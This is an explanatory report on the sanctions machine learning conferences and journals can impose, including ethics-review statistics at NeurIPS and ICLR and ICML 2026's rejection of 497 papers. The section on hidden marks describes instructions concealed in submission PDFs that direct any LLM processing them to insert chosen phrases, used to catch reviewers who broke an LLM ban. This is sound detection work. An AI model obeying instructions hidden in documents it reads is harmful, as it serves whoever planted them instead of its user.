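# What sanctions machine learning conferences and journals can impose, and whether they deter

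## What a conference or journal can withhold, and who decides

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers publish mainly at a handful of large yearly conferences and, to a lesser extent, in journals. Most also post preprints, which are papers that nobody has yet reviewed, on public servers. Conferences, journals and preprint servers are the field's venues, the bodies that decide what to publish or host. Venues write rules on honesty, reviewing and research ethics, and impose sanctions on people who break them. A venue can reject a paper without reading it, withdraw an acceptance, or exclude a researcher for years. Whether such sanctions deter misconduct is an open question, and it is even less clear whether they could discourage unsafe research or the release of AI models without adequate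 safeguards. Both questions depend on what venues can withhold.

### How machine learning papers get published

In machine learning the conference paper is the real publication, whereas in biology or medicine a conference talk previews a journal article. The best-known machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the main track accepted 5,290, or 24.52%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML (2026) counted 24,661 main-track submissions and 6,552 acceptances for its 2026 conference.

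Each conference selects papers on a yearly schedule. NeurIPS set 6 May 2026 in its call for papers as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for notifying authors, ahead of a conference in December. Between those dates, the whole process runs on OpenReview, a website that stores the papers, assigns reviewers and hosts the discussion between reviewers and authors. Several reviewers score each paper without knowing who wrote it. An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends decisions. The program chairs are researchers who rank above the area chairs, run one year's selection and make most of the decisions on penalties.

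Almost nobody in this chain is paid. The position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) describes the reviewers as "uncompensated volunteers or conscripts". The conscripts are reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other people's submissions as a condition of submitting their own. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explained in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors had to nominate a reciprocal reviewer for every paper, and that anyone with four or more papers had to serve as a reviewer, area chair or organiser.

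A paper is often public before reviewers read it. Authors post preprints on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, and conferences tolerate this. NeurIPS (2026) permits preprints that carry the authors' names in its main track handbook, and only instructs reviewers not to search for them. Area chairs give an arXiv paper the same standing as a published one when they judge whose idea came first.

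So acceptance does little to make a result available and mostly certifies the people who produced it. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) quotes the researcher Sankaralingam on the conflict between spreading all sound research quickly and "scarce credentialing for prestige and career advancement". The remark is about peer review in computer architecture, a neighbouring field that also publishes at conferences, but it fits machine learning well. Universities and companies use acceptances at the big conferences as a quick measure of job candidates, and a doctoral student with none has a hard time finding a job.

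### What a venue has to take away

Acceptance is therefore the main thing a conference can withhold, and rejection matters more because each conference meets only once a year. If NeurIPS rejects a paper in September, its author can submit it to ICML, but the ICML 2027 deadline is 22 January and the conference opens on 31 July. Unless another venue accepts the paper sooner, the author presents it almost eight months later than planned, when the result may be obsolete.

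A conference also controls who can attend. Places have become scarce at ICML, where in-person registration sold out for the first time in 2026, with 20,456 people on site at the opening, compared with 2,429 in 2017. For its 2026 meeting, spread over Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one registration per accepted paper in its core tracks and left the other co-authors to compete with the general public for places. NeurIPS also reserves the right to revoke a paper's acceptance if no author attends to present it, whereas ICML let authors stay at home in 2026 and still published their papers.

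Organisers can also withhold prizes, speaking slots, and appointments as reviewer or area chair. A venue can remove a paper from its proceedings or post a notice against it.

Other institutions control nearly everything else that matters to a researcher. Employers control jobs and salaries, funders control grants, and companies and universities control the computing power needed for large experiments. A conference cannot take a preprint down from arXiv, which applies its own rules, or recall a model that is already on the internet. In its handbook, NeurIPS asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only "with necessary safeguards", but the remedies it provides are rejecting the paper, revoking its published status, and penalizing the people involved.

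### The range of penalties

The lightest penalty in the NeurIPS handbook is a delay of a few days. An author who is late reviewing other people's papers has to wait to see the reviews of their own, and so do their co-authors. At worst, they lose the first five days of the period for responding to reviewers.

NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (19 September 2024) covers more serious offences by authors and reviewers, such as collusion, falsified results and coercion. The lightest penalty is a formal or informal warning. The organisers may also require an apology or mediation, or expel the offender from a particular conference without a refund. Suspension is much more severe. It can cover attending, submitting papers and reviewing, and it can last for a set number of conferences, permanently, or indefinitely until NeurIPS decides to review the case. Beyond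 suspension, NeurIPS may report the offender to an employer, a university, a funding agency or the police. The organisers can combine these measures and take any other action they consider appropriate.

In the last two steps, unlike the others, NeurIPS asks someone else to punish. A university can dismiss a professor, and a government funder can go as far as debarment, which bars a person from public research money for a period. But the university or funder will make its own inquiry, and may find that nothing happened or decide that the matter is unimportant.

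NeurIPS's older *Code of Conduct Procedures*, which deals with behaviour such as harassment, has a similar list of sanctions but adds training at the offender's expense and restitution for damage to another participant's property or reputation. Complaints about behaviour go to human resources professionals trained in investigations, who respond within 24 hours during a conference. Complaints about collusion or false data go to the program chairs, who are researchers also responsible for running the conference.

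### From complaint to penalty at NeurIPS

Under the 2024 policy, the program chairs investigate a case themselves or appoint a person or sub-committee to investigate and report back. The chairs then decide whether someone broke the rules. If so, they recommend a penalty to the board of directors of the NeurIPS foundation, but cannot impose it themselves. The board may consult outside lawyers or anyone else it thinks necessary, then votes by simple majority to adopt the recommendation or substitute a harsher or milder penalty.

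The accused can appeal in writing to a separate body, the Ethics & Grievance Committee, before the penalty takes effect. The policy also provides for confidentiality and a presumption of innocence throughout. These protections are more than many private associations offer, but the policy sets no deadline for any step and no standard of proof, and it does not specify what the committee can do if it finds an appeal convincing.

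It also contains no rule on conflicts of interest among the judges, which is awkward in a field where so many people have worked together. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2024* lists fifteen officers and members, nine of them employed by Google, Apple or Microsoft. Most cases will not involve those companies, but a case about the conduct of a large industrial laboratory would put some of its own staff, or its competitors' staff, on the panel. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* is more explicit on a related point, requiring a program chair with close ties to a paper's authors to leave the decision on that paper to the other chairs.

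### The quicker route

Most sanctions never go to a board. In a desk rejection, the organisers reject a paper for breaking the rules, whatever the reviewers thought of its merit. Chairs can do this within days. The usual grounds are too many pages, the wrong format, or an author's name left in the text. NeurIPS also desk-rejects papers whose authors have sent the same work to another venue, and it can do so until the program is final.

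Chairs have recently also used rejection to punish authors' conduct as reviewers. In 2025 NeurIPS reversed decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for conferences on language technology, stated in *Incentives 2026* that authors had until 7 January 2026 to register as reviewers, and that the organisers would automatically desk-reject the papers of anyone who missed the date. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML had desk-rejected 497 papers over their authors' conduct as reviewers.

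If NeurIPS identifies collusion or plagiarism while it is choosing papers, the handbook entitles the accused to reply, after which the program chairs deliberate "and their decision will be final". The handbook gives the short time available as the reason. Yet the possible penalties include rejection of every paper the person has under consideration, a report to their home institution, and sanctions at future conferences. These powers are hard to reconcile with the 2024 policy, under which the board handles collusion and an appeal comes before any sanction. Perhaps the chairs make the final decision on the current year's papers and the board decides on longer-lasting penalties, but neither text specifies this.

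The amount of procedure therefore depends on the type of penalty, not on how much harm it does. A formal warning under the 2024 policy requires an investigation, a recommendation, a majority vote and a chance to appeal. A desk rejection requires none of these, though it may be far worse than a warning for a student about to look for a job.

The obvious defence of a less formal process at conferences is speed. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery), a large professional society, has handled complaints under its Code of Ethics more like a court. Under a 2022 version of its procedures, it aimed to finish the preliminary inquiry alone within six months. A member who rejected the result could then get a hearing before the society's council or a panel of three council members drawn at random, and could appeal after that. In 2026, NeurIPS took twenty weeks to get from its submission deadline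 to its decisions. Chairs who followed the ACM's timetable would still be making inquiries when the paper was presented.

### Where the power comes from and where it runs out

A conference's authority over researchers comes from terms they accept when they submit or review, not from statute. Under the 2024 NeurIPS policy, every author and reviewer agrees to a limited waiver of privacy in their name, employer and academic background. They also grant NeurIPS a licence to share their papers and reviews, including those that predate the policy, with related organisations for integrity checks. ICLR's organisers likewise base their 2026 penalties on a Code of Ethics in which the conference reserves the right to "reject and refuse the presentation of any scientific work" that breaches the code. People who never submit, review or attend have not agreed to such terms, and a conference has nothing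 to withhold from them.

Consent also limits the evidence a conference can gather. NeurIPS can search only what passes through its own systems, which is papers, scores, comments, dates, and authors' and reviewers' names and employers. If two reviewers keep giving each other's papers top marks, the pattern will be visible in those records, but no program chair can demand to see the messages on their phones in which they arranged it. A chair can ask for a laboratory's raw data and reject the paper if the authors refuse, but cannot enter the laboratory or put anyone under oath.

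ICML's program chairs all changed between 2026 and 2027. The four chairs for 2026 were Alekh Agarwal, Miroslav Dudik, Sharon Li and Martin Jaggi, and Huang, Mairal and colleagues sign *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* as the next year's five chairs. A three-year suspension therefore depends on people who did not impose it and may never have seen the evidence. Boards and written records provide some continuity, and ICML keeps a list of offenders' names that it may show to other venues on request.

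The people who decide on sanctions have other jobs. NeurIPS (2026) describes its organising committee as volunteers, and the 2025 chairs admitted that they had time to check by hand many, but not all, of the papers with unusual scores. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) finds almost exponential growth in AI publications over a decade and argues that this growth may both tempt authors into misconduct and make it harder to catch. Another position paper, *Want Better ML Reviews? Stop Asking Nicely and Start Incentivizing with a Credit System* (2026), argues that polite requests will not improve reviewing and that conferences need enforceable rules, together with credits that reviewers can earn and spend. That may be right, but conferences would still need people with the time to enforce the rules.

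Enforcers take personal risks too. After an attack on OpenReview in late 2025, ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025) warned the community against harassment, threats and misuse of information. Venues also risk lawsuits. A researcher who loses a job because a conference reported them to their employer may well sue, and a venue that cannot compel evidence may struggle to prove its allegations. NeurIPS seems to have considered this, since its 2024 policy mentions outside counsel and the foundation's list includes a legal advisor. Such caution favours penalties that a venue can impose alone, on evidence it already holds, and desk rejection is the clearest example.

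### Journals

The field's journals work under less time pressure than its conferences. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accept papers on a rolling schedule (NeurIPS, 2026), so an editor who suspects misconduct can hold a paper for as long as an inquiry takes. A rejection also sets the author back less, because there is no yearly deadline to miss.

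Journals have no event registrations or presentation slots of their own to withhold, but some of their papers are presented at conferences. NeurIPS invited 88 journal papers to its 2026 meeting, 64 of them from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. An author suspended from NeurIPS could still publish in any of these journals, but could not attend the conference to present the paper.

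## Ethics review at NeurIPS, 2020 to 2026

Ethics review considers the harm a paper might do outside the conference, unlike a desk rejection for a late review or for breaking the page limit. NeurIPS introduced it in 2020. When someone in the ordinary review raises a concern, people with knowledge of subjects such as privacy, law or discrimination give the submission a second reading. The conference can then reject technically sound research because of its risks, but it has almost never done so. It rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and one from the main track in 2021.

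### From flag to decision

Under the 2026 rules, any reviewer or area chair can flag a paper for a possible breach of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. The code dates from April 2023 and covers the treatment of research participants, data handling, and consequences for society such as surveillance and discrimination. Most of its clauses are requests that authors consider or disclose something, but a few are outright prohibitions. For example, NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

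In its guidelines for the track on datasets and evaluations, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to flag a paper only when it seems to raise an issue under the code and they are not confident enough to judge its severity or suggest a remedy. For example, a reviewer should flag a paper if its dataset for testing child-safety features lacks proper access controls and the reviewer does not know the usual practice in that field. A collection of news articles with unfiltered racist content does not need a flag if the reviewer can explain the problem and propose a solution. Since reviewers should settle the easy cases themselves, the number of flags is a poor measure of how many papers raised ethical concerns.

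The ethics reviewers are volunteers who take up to five papers each. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) describes the flag as a claim that they must "validate or disprove". They also look for concerns that the ordinary reviewers missed, judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, and suggest further measures. The authors need not remove the risk completely. They see the comments and can reply, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider the comments and any reply when they decide on the paper.

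Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main reviews as "the sole decision-making process" for acceptance and adds that ethics review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process". The organisers may, however, reject a paper for a gross violation of the code after considering what the ethics reviewers recommend. In past cases the harshest outcome was an ordinary rejection, in which the organisers gave the authors substantial guidance and relevant citations and invited them to revise the paper and submit it again.

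It has not always been clear who makes that decision. The program chairs made it in 2021, but NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* reserved it for area chairs. The 2026 handbook gives it to the program chairs.

A conditional acceptance takes effect only if the authors make the changes that the chairs require. Ethics can also affect a decision less visibly, through reviewers' scores. On the 2026 review form, "unaddressed ethical considerations" are one of the grounds for the lowest overall score, and the two highest scores are open only to papers that have none. A reviewer can therefore get a paper rejected for ethical reasons without anyone recording an ethical rejection. The official counts probably understate how often ethics affects a decision, though nobody can say by how much.

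### The 2020 pilot

In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. It also warned that it might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", according to a passage that Ofer reproduced on the forum LessWrong.

The program chairs appointed an ethics advisor and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, who read only those flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers qualified. According to the chairs' account, which Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes, they rejected four and accepted seven conditionally. Some authors had to rewrite their discussion of risks, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset. The four rejections amount to 31% of the papers that got an ethics review and 0.04% of the year's submissions. (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues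 (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, date the power to reject on ethical grounds alone to 2021, but the call for papers and the chairs' own figures both contradict this.)

In the post on Computational Complexity, a theoretical computer science blog, the writer accepted that there might be legitimate reasons for the four rejections, such as a breach of professional ethics or biased data, but could not tell what criteria the chairs had used. The writer worried about the fine line between rejecting a paper for such reasons and rejecting it because one dislikes its findings or research questions.

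### 2021, the year with the fullest record

NeurIPS expanded the process the following year, as Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to every flagged paper, including papers with no chance of acceptance, so that all authors could learn from the comments. They thought that reviewing only the likely acceptances would have turned the process into a filter.

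Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The most common concerns were harmful applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47). The ethics reviewers' expertise did not closely match the concerns raised. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 knew about discrimination and bias, which came up in 34 papers, while 13 knew about legal compliance, which came up in 28.

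In most cases the ethics reviewers found nothing serious enough to prevent publication, and they often just asked the authors to discuss an issue at more length. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. With more time, it might have been a ninth conditional acceptance. The dataset track, which joined the process late, had ten flagged papers and rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons.

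NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, which is about 0.4% of flagged papers and 0.01% of submissions. These rates understate the strength of the process, because most flagged papers would have been rejected anyway. NeurIPS accepted only 16% of them, or about 42. Adding the ethical rejection gives roughly 43 flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to publish, and nine of these, about one in five, faced a demand that their authors could not ignore. In 2020 the figure was eleven out of thirteen. Either the papers that reached the ethics reviewers in 2020 were much worse, or the organisers later became more lenient.

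### Which papers get a flag

A paper gets an ethics review only if someone flags it. The 2021 review form, which *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reproduces, asked each reviewer whether the paper needed an ethics review and what expertise would be useful. Reviewers rarely agreed on which papers to flag. Of the flagged papers, 97% were flagged by a single reviewer and only eight by more than one.

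A better test comes from an experiment that year, in which NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees to measure how consistent its decisions were. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 of these papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers were responding to something real. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. This seriously weakens ethics review as a deterrent to risky work, because an author whose paper deserves scrutiny has good reason to expect that it will escape.

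The specialists did not agree much better. Bengio and colleagues report that at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, and that both saw none in 58% of those cases. Applied to the 202 papers with two reviews, these percentages give about 71 papers that both specialists cleared, 52 on which they disagreed, and 79 on which both saw an issue. So neither specialist saw an ethical problem in more than a third of these flagged papers. Some reviewers had flagged papers because the results were badly presented, and others had reported plagiarism, which the form listed as an ethical issue by mistake.

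Reviewers also missed papers that they should have flagged, which the program chairs found late in the process by running keyword searches over the submissions. Some of these papers used datasets that their creators had already withdrawn for ethical reasons, and others were about surveillance or generating faces and voices. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs run such searches systematically and not rely on reviewers alone.

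### 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the organisers invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed. Flags remained unreliable. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track, 115 of them without any category of concern. A manual check of all 115 found no apparent ethical issue in 103. The chairs again used keyword searches to find papers reviewers had missed.

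The dataset track produced the more serious cases. Reviewers flagged 81 papers there, and the ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31. The ethics chairs classed the problem as minor in two papers and serious in 25. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the other four, whose problems they considered more severe, and left the decision to the track's own chairs. Luccioni and colleagues do not report what the track chairs decided. On OpenReview, people asked whether ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, two years after the call for papers had said they could.

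The two official posts give different totals for flagged papers in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues report 500, with 419 in the main track and 81 in the dataset track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) reported 474, with 362 and 112 in the same tracks. The comparison between years below uses 474, because the later post covers both years and gives the number of submissions for each. The choice makes little difference, since the share of flagged submissions is 4.4% using 474 and 4.6% using 500. The severity ratings appear only in the earlier post.

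In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.77%. The rate in the dataset track fell by more than half, from 25.06% to 10.96%. The ethics co-chairs took these trends to mean that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Main-track reviewers now had to name at least one area of concern, a field they had left blank for 80 flagged papers in 2022. Without those 80, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. Reviewers who would once have left the field blank may also have ticked whichever area seemed closest.

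Outsiders can count NeurIPS's ethical rejections only for 2020 and 2021. The co-chairs did not report how many papers they had accepted conditionally or rejected on ethical grounds in 2023, and NeurIPS appears to have published no ethics-review counts for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The program chairs' long post on the 2025 review process does not mention ethics review. Individual cases have also become harder to study. Liu and colleagues could read the ethics reviews of every accepted paper from 2021, but under the 2024 guidelines these reviews become public only if the authors choose.

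### Practice at other conferences

In 2023 ICLR chose papers for ethics review differently, giving priority to those with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 so that its specialists spent less time on papers that would be rejected anyway. Its program chairs went through 190 flagged papers themselves and passed the harder ones to an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 in detail. The chairs accepted five papers conditionally. They either accepted the others after the authors clarified matters or rejected them on technical merit, so it seems no paper was rejected on ethical grounds.

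Reviewers in language technology flagged papers more readily. At the 2021 meeting of NAACL, the field's North American conference, they flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8% (NAACL, 2021), nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) lists seven conditional acceptances, most of which depended on authors clarifying how they had conducted research on human subjects. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers must justify each flag in writing, and the ethics chairs assess the flag before assigning a full review. Either step would have spared NeurIPS much of its manual sorting in 2022. ICML's 2026 form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), still makes explaining a flag optional.

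### Educating or policing

The people who built the NeurIPS process never intended it to reject many papers. Bengio and colleagues called it "educational, not prohibitive" and wanted it to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. Luccioni and colleagues preferred to establish norms that guide and educate researchers "rather than to impose penalties", because laws, ethical standards and access to institutional review boards (the committees that approve research on human subjects) differ between countries. A rigid requirement would therefore be hardest on authors without access to a board. They also noted that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own internal reviews.

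The 2023 guidelines give a further reason. Most machine learning papers describe general-purpose methods, and harm often comes from the accumulated progress of many papers, so it is difficult to blame any one of them. The guidelines conclude that ethics "should guide, not limit" scientific discovery. The figures from 2021 suggest another reason. Two specialists so often disagree about whether a paper has an ethical problem that frequent rejection would punish some authors largely because of which reviewers they were assigned.

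The opposing argument is that a review that almost never rejects a paper sets no limit. Authors who are confident of their technical results can expect to publish if they add a paragraph on risks. Computer security researchers have faced the same problem. The interviewees in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, widely saw the right to reject on ethical grounds as essential for keeping unethical research out of the proceedings, protecting the conference's reputation and enforcing the community's standards. But the study also found that rejection on its own raises awareness only in the person rejected.

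NeurIPS already has the right to reject papers, but people disagree about when it should. The hardest cases are papers whose risks are common to a whole line of research. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews from 2021 and found 14 in which the reviewer treated the problem as belonging to a larger field. One ethics reviewer wrote that the potential for misuse of an image generation paper was hardly unique to its technique and should not prevent acceptance. Another defended the use of questionable but established datasets, arguing that one set of authors should not have to answer for them.

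This reasoning is partly right, because it would be unfair to reject one paper for a fault it shares with hundreds of others in the same proceedings. But if reviewers always excuse a paper because its field has the same problem, the conference will never reject anything from that field for that problem, however dangerous the field becomes. I do not see how case-by-case review could avoid this without a general rule, such as the prohibition on research into more lethal weapons.

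### What authors changed

If ethics review educates authors, those who receive ethical criticism should act on it. Liu and colleagues studied 96 ethics reviews from 2021. Reviewers recommended adding material to the paper in 64 of them and removing material in six. In about half, they asked the authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in about a quarter they asked for steps to reduce it. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. These replies were only promises, though, and NeurIPS verified the changes only when it had made acceptance conditional on them.

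All eight papers conditionally accepted in 2021 met their conditions. This is good evidence that authors will comply when publication depends on it, but weaker evidence that a conference can secure difficult changes. The chairs imposed conditions that authors could meet in the few weeks before the final version was due, and rejected the one paper for which this was impossible, which partly explains the full compliance.

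*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) applies a harder test by examining what authors do once the conference no longer has power over them. It studies ICLR, which unlike NeurIPS publishes all its submissions and reviews. Among 47,893 submissions, the team found 2,498 with ethics flags, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these, read each candidate pair by hand, and confirmed 446 matches. For each match, they compared the part that had raised the concern with the same part of the later version.

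They saw no change related to the concern in 217 cases. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed how they described the work, for example by adding a discussion of harms. These two groups make up 83% of the total. The authors had changed their methods or procedures in only the remaining 76, by removing information that identified people, obtaining consent, restricting access to data or adding safety evaluations.

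Some flags are false alarms, and an author who ignores one has done nothing wrong. If ICLR's flags were as unreliable as those at NeurIPS in 2021, when both specialists cleared about 35% of the papers they read, then the 76 changed papers would be about 26% of those with a real issue, rather than 17%. The study also misses authors who dropped a project because of a flag, and it found later versions of only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. However, some of the 76 papers may have changed for reasons unrelated to ethics, which would make the 17% too high. None of these corrections is likely to raise the share above half.

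The correspondence between authors and reviewers suggests why. Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of each paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Three authors agreed to interviews, too few to generalize from. One called reviews "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a "coin flip", which seems a reasonable description of flagging in 2021.

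This counts against the educational case, because a lesson that authors have absorbed should survive a rejection. But it does not mean that more rejections would work better. Every paper in the ICLR sample had already been rejected or withdrawn, and most of the authors took the same methods elsewhere. A rejection at one venue does not bind the next, whose reviewers may never learn that anyone objected.

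Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and explain whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the issue without showing the earlier review to the new committee. They also suggest an ethics check before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments. Disclosure would make it harder to avoid a flag by resubmitting, but it relies on authors to report themselves, and conferences would need many more ethics reviewers to follow up on a thousand flags a year.

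## ICML 2026: 497 papers rejected for their authors' conduct as reviewers

In March 2026 ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, for reasons unrelated to their content. Each paper had an author who had used an AI system while reviewing other people's work, after agreeing not to. By comparison, NeurIPS rejected five main-track papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and 2021 combined. The ICML case is unusually well documented because the organisers published their method and later surveyed the reviewers.

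### Two reviewing policies

Large language models (LLMs) such as those behind ChatGPT can produce a plausible review of a paper in seconds. ICML banned reviewers from using them in 2025, and its organisers surveyed past reviewers before the 2026 conference. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred to review under a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some use. As authors, about half would have insisted on a ban for their own papers. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, but the chairs concluded from the split that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field.

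They therefore wrote two policies. The conservative policy prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spell checkers. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own prose, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review.

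Authors could require the conservative policy for their papers, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, the organisers' follow-up study, reports that 16% of the reviewers who gave a preference wanted the conservative policy, 34% wanted the permissive one, and half would accept either. The chairs then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. They did not assign the conservative policy to anyone who had asked for the permissive one, but 486 reviewers recruited late had to follow the conservative policy without being offered a choice.

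Some reviewers probably accepted the ban because a co-author wanted it, since anyone whose own paper required the conservative policy had to be willing to review under it. But they can hardly have missed the rule, because OpenReview displayed each reviewer's policy on their main page and on every paper they had to review. ICML had also warned in the policy that the chairs might desk-reject the papers of reviewers who broke it.

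### The hidden marks

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, invisible to a human reader, for any LLM processing the file to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew each paper's two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 that they had compiled. If a reviewer uploaded the paper to an LLM and pasted the output into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. Software searched each review for that paper's pair, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it.

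The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It needs no assumptions about how people write, because the organisers choose the phrases at random and the reviewer has no way of knowing which ones they chose. Statistical AI-text detectors, by contrast, estimate whether a passage resembles machine writing and can mistake a person's style for a chatbot's.

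A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion different pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair for a paper is below one in ten billion. The chance of a false flag somewhere in the conference is higher, because reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy and an ordinary review may contain several dictionary phrases by coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false flag among these reviews at one in 10,000. That is consistent with the first figure if a typical review contains about eight of the phrases. Eight phrases make 28 pairs, and 28 chances in 14.4 billion, repeated over 53,000 reviews, come to about one in 10,000.

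Few misconduct cases rest on evidence this strong, but it proves only that an LLM processed the paper and that some of the LLM's output reached the review. The reviewer may also have read the paper carefully. The chairs wrote that they were making no judgment about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and a complete ban did not require one.

The marks also miss a lot of language model use. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the chairs acknowledged that the measure was not hard to circumvent and might catch only the most careless use. The measure was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

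### The penalties

The search identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The chairs deleted all 795. Fifty-one of the reviewers had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews, and the chairs deleted their other reviews too and removed these reviewers from the pool.

The chairs then turned to the offenders' own papers. If the reciprocal reviewer whom a paper's authors had nominated was among the 506, the chairs rejected the paper. This accounted for 497 papers and 398 reviewers, some of whom more than one paper had nominated. The other 108 offenders were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost no papers. The same breach could therefore cost one person a year's work and another almost nothing. (The chairs first announced that all 506 were reciprocal reviewers, and corrected the figure on 26 March.)

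ICML accepted 26.6% of its submissions that year. If the 497 papers were of average quality, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted.

The sanctions also burdened other people. Area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews in the middle of the process, and some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so their reviewers had wasted their time. The announcement mentions no hearing before the rejections and no appeal afterwards, although the chairs later thanked the reviewers who had written to accept responsibility.

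### How many breaches went undetected

In July 2026 the organisers invited reviewers and area chairs to complete an anonymous survey, excluding those they had already caught. Of the 732 respondents who said they had reviewed under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM.

About 11,000 reviewers worked under that policy, so the 506 offenders are a little under 5% of them. If 22.5% of the others also broke the rule, roughly 2,400 people went undetected, and the marks caught about one offender in six. This estimate is rough because only a small fraction of reviewers answered the survey, and 41% of those who answered a question about awards had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this only raises the 22.5% to 23.3%, but conscientious people may be more likely to answer, and some offenders will not have admitted breaking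 the rule even in an anonymous survey. Both would mean that the marks caught an even smaller share of offenders.

The undetected breaches were probably milder on average. Across both policies, reviewers most often reported using LLMs to polish their own writing, which is much less worrying than pasting in a review that an LLM wrote.

The permissive policy went almost entirely unenforced. Of the reviewers under it, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use, and 14.8% had asked an LLM about a paper's strengths or weaknesses. The hidden phrases flagged about 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews written under this policy, but the chairs took no action because these reviewers were allowed to upload papers, and the chairs could not tell from the phrases what a reviewer had asked the LLM to do. The penalties therefore depended more on what the organisers could prove than on how badly someone had behaved.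 A reviewer who let an LLM judge a paper under the permissive policy kept their own submissions, while one who pasted in an LLM's summary under the conservative policy could lose theirs.

### When one breach costs every paper

ICML could have gone further. Its rules on peer review distinguish between breaches that cost an author one paper and breaches that can cost all of them. A paper that exceeds the page limit, ignores the required format or reveals its authors' names risks only its own rejection. ICML may reject every submission by the same author for four other kinds of breach:

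- neglecting reviewing duties, which includes missing deadlines, writing poor reviews and breaking the LLM policy
- failing to cite and discuss one's own related submissions to the same conference
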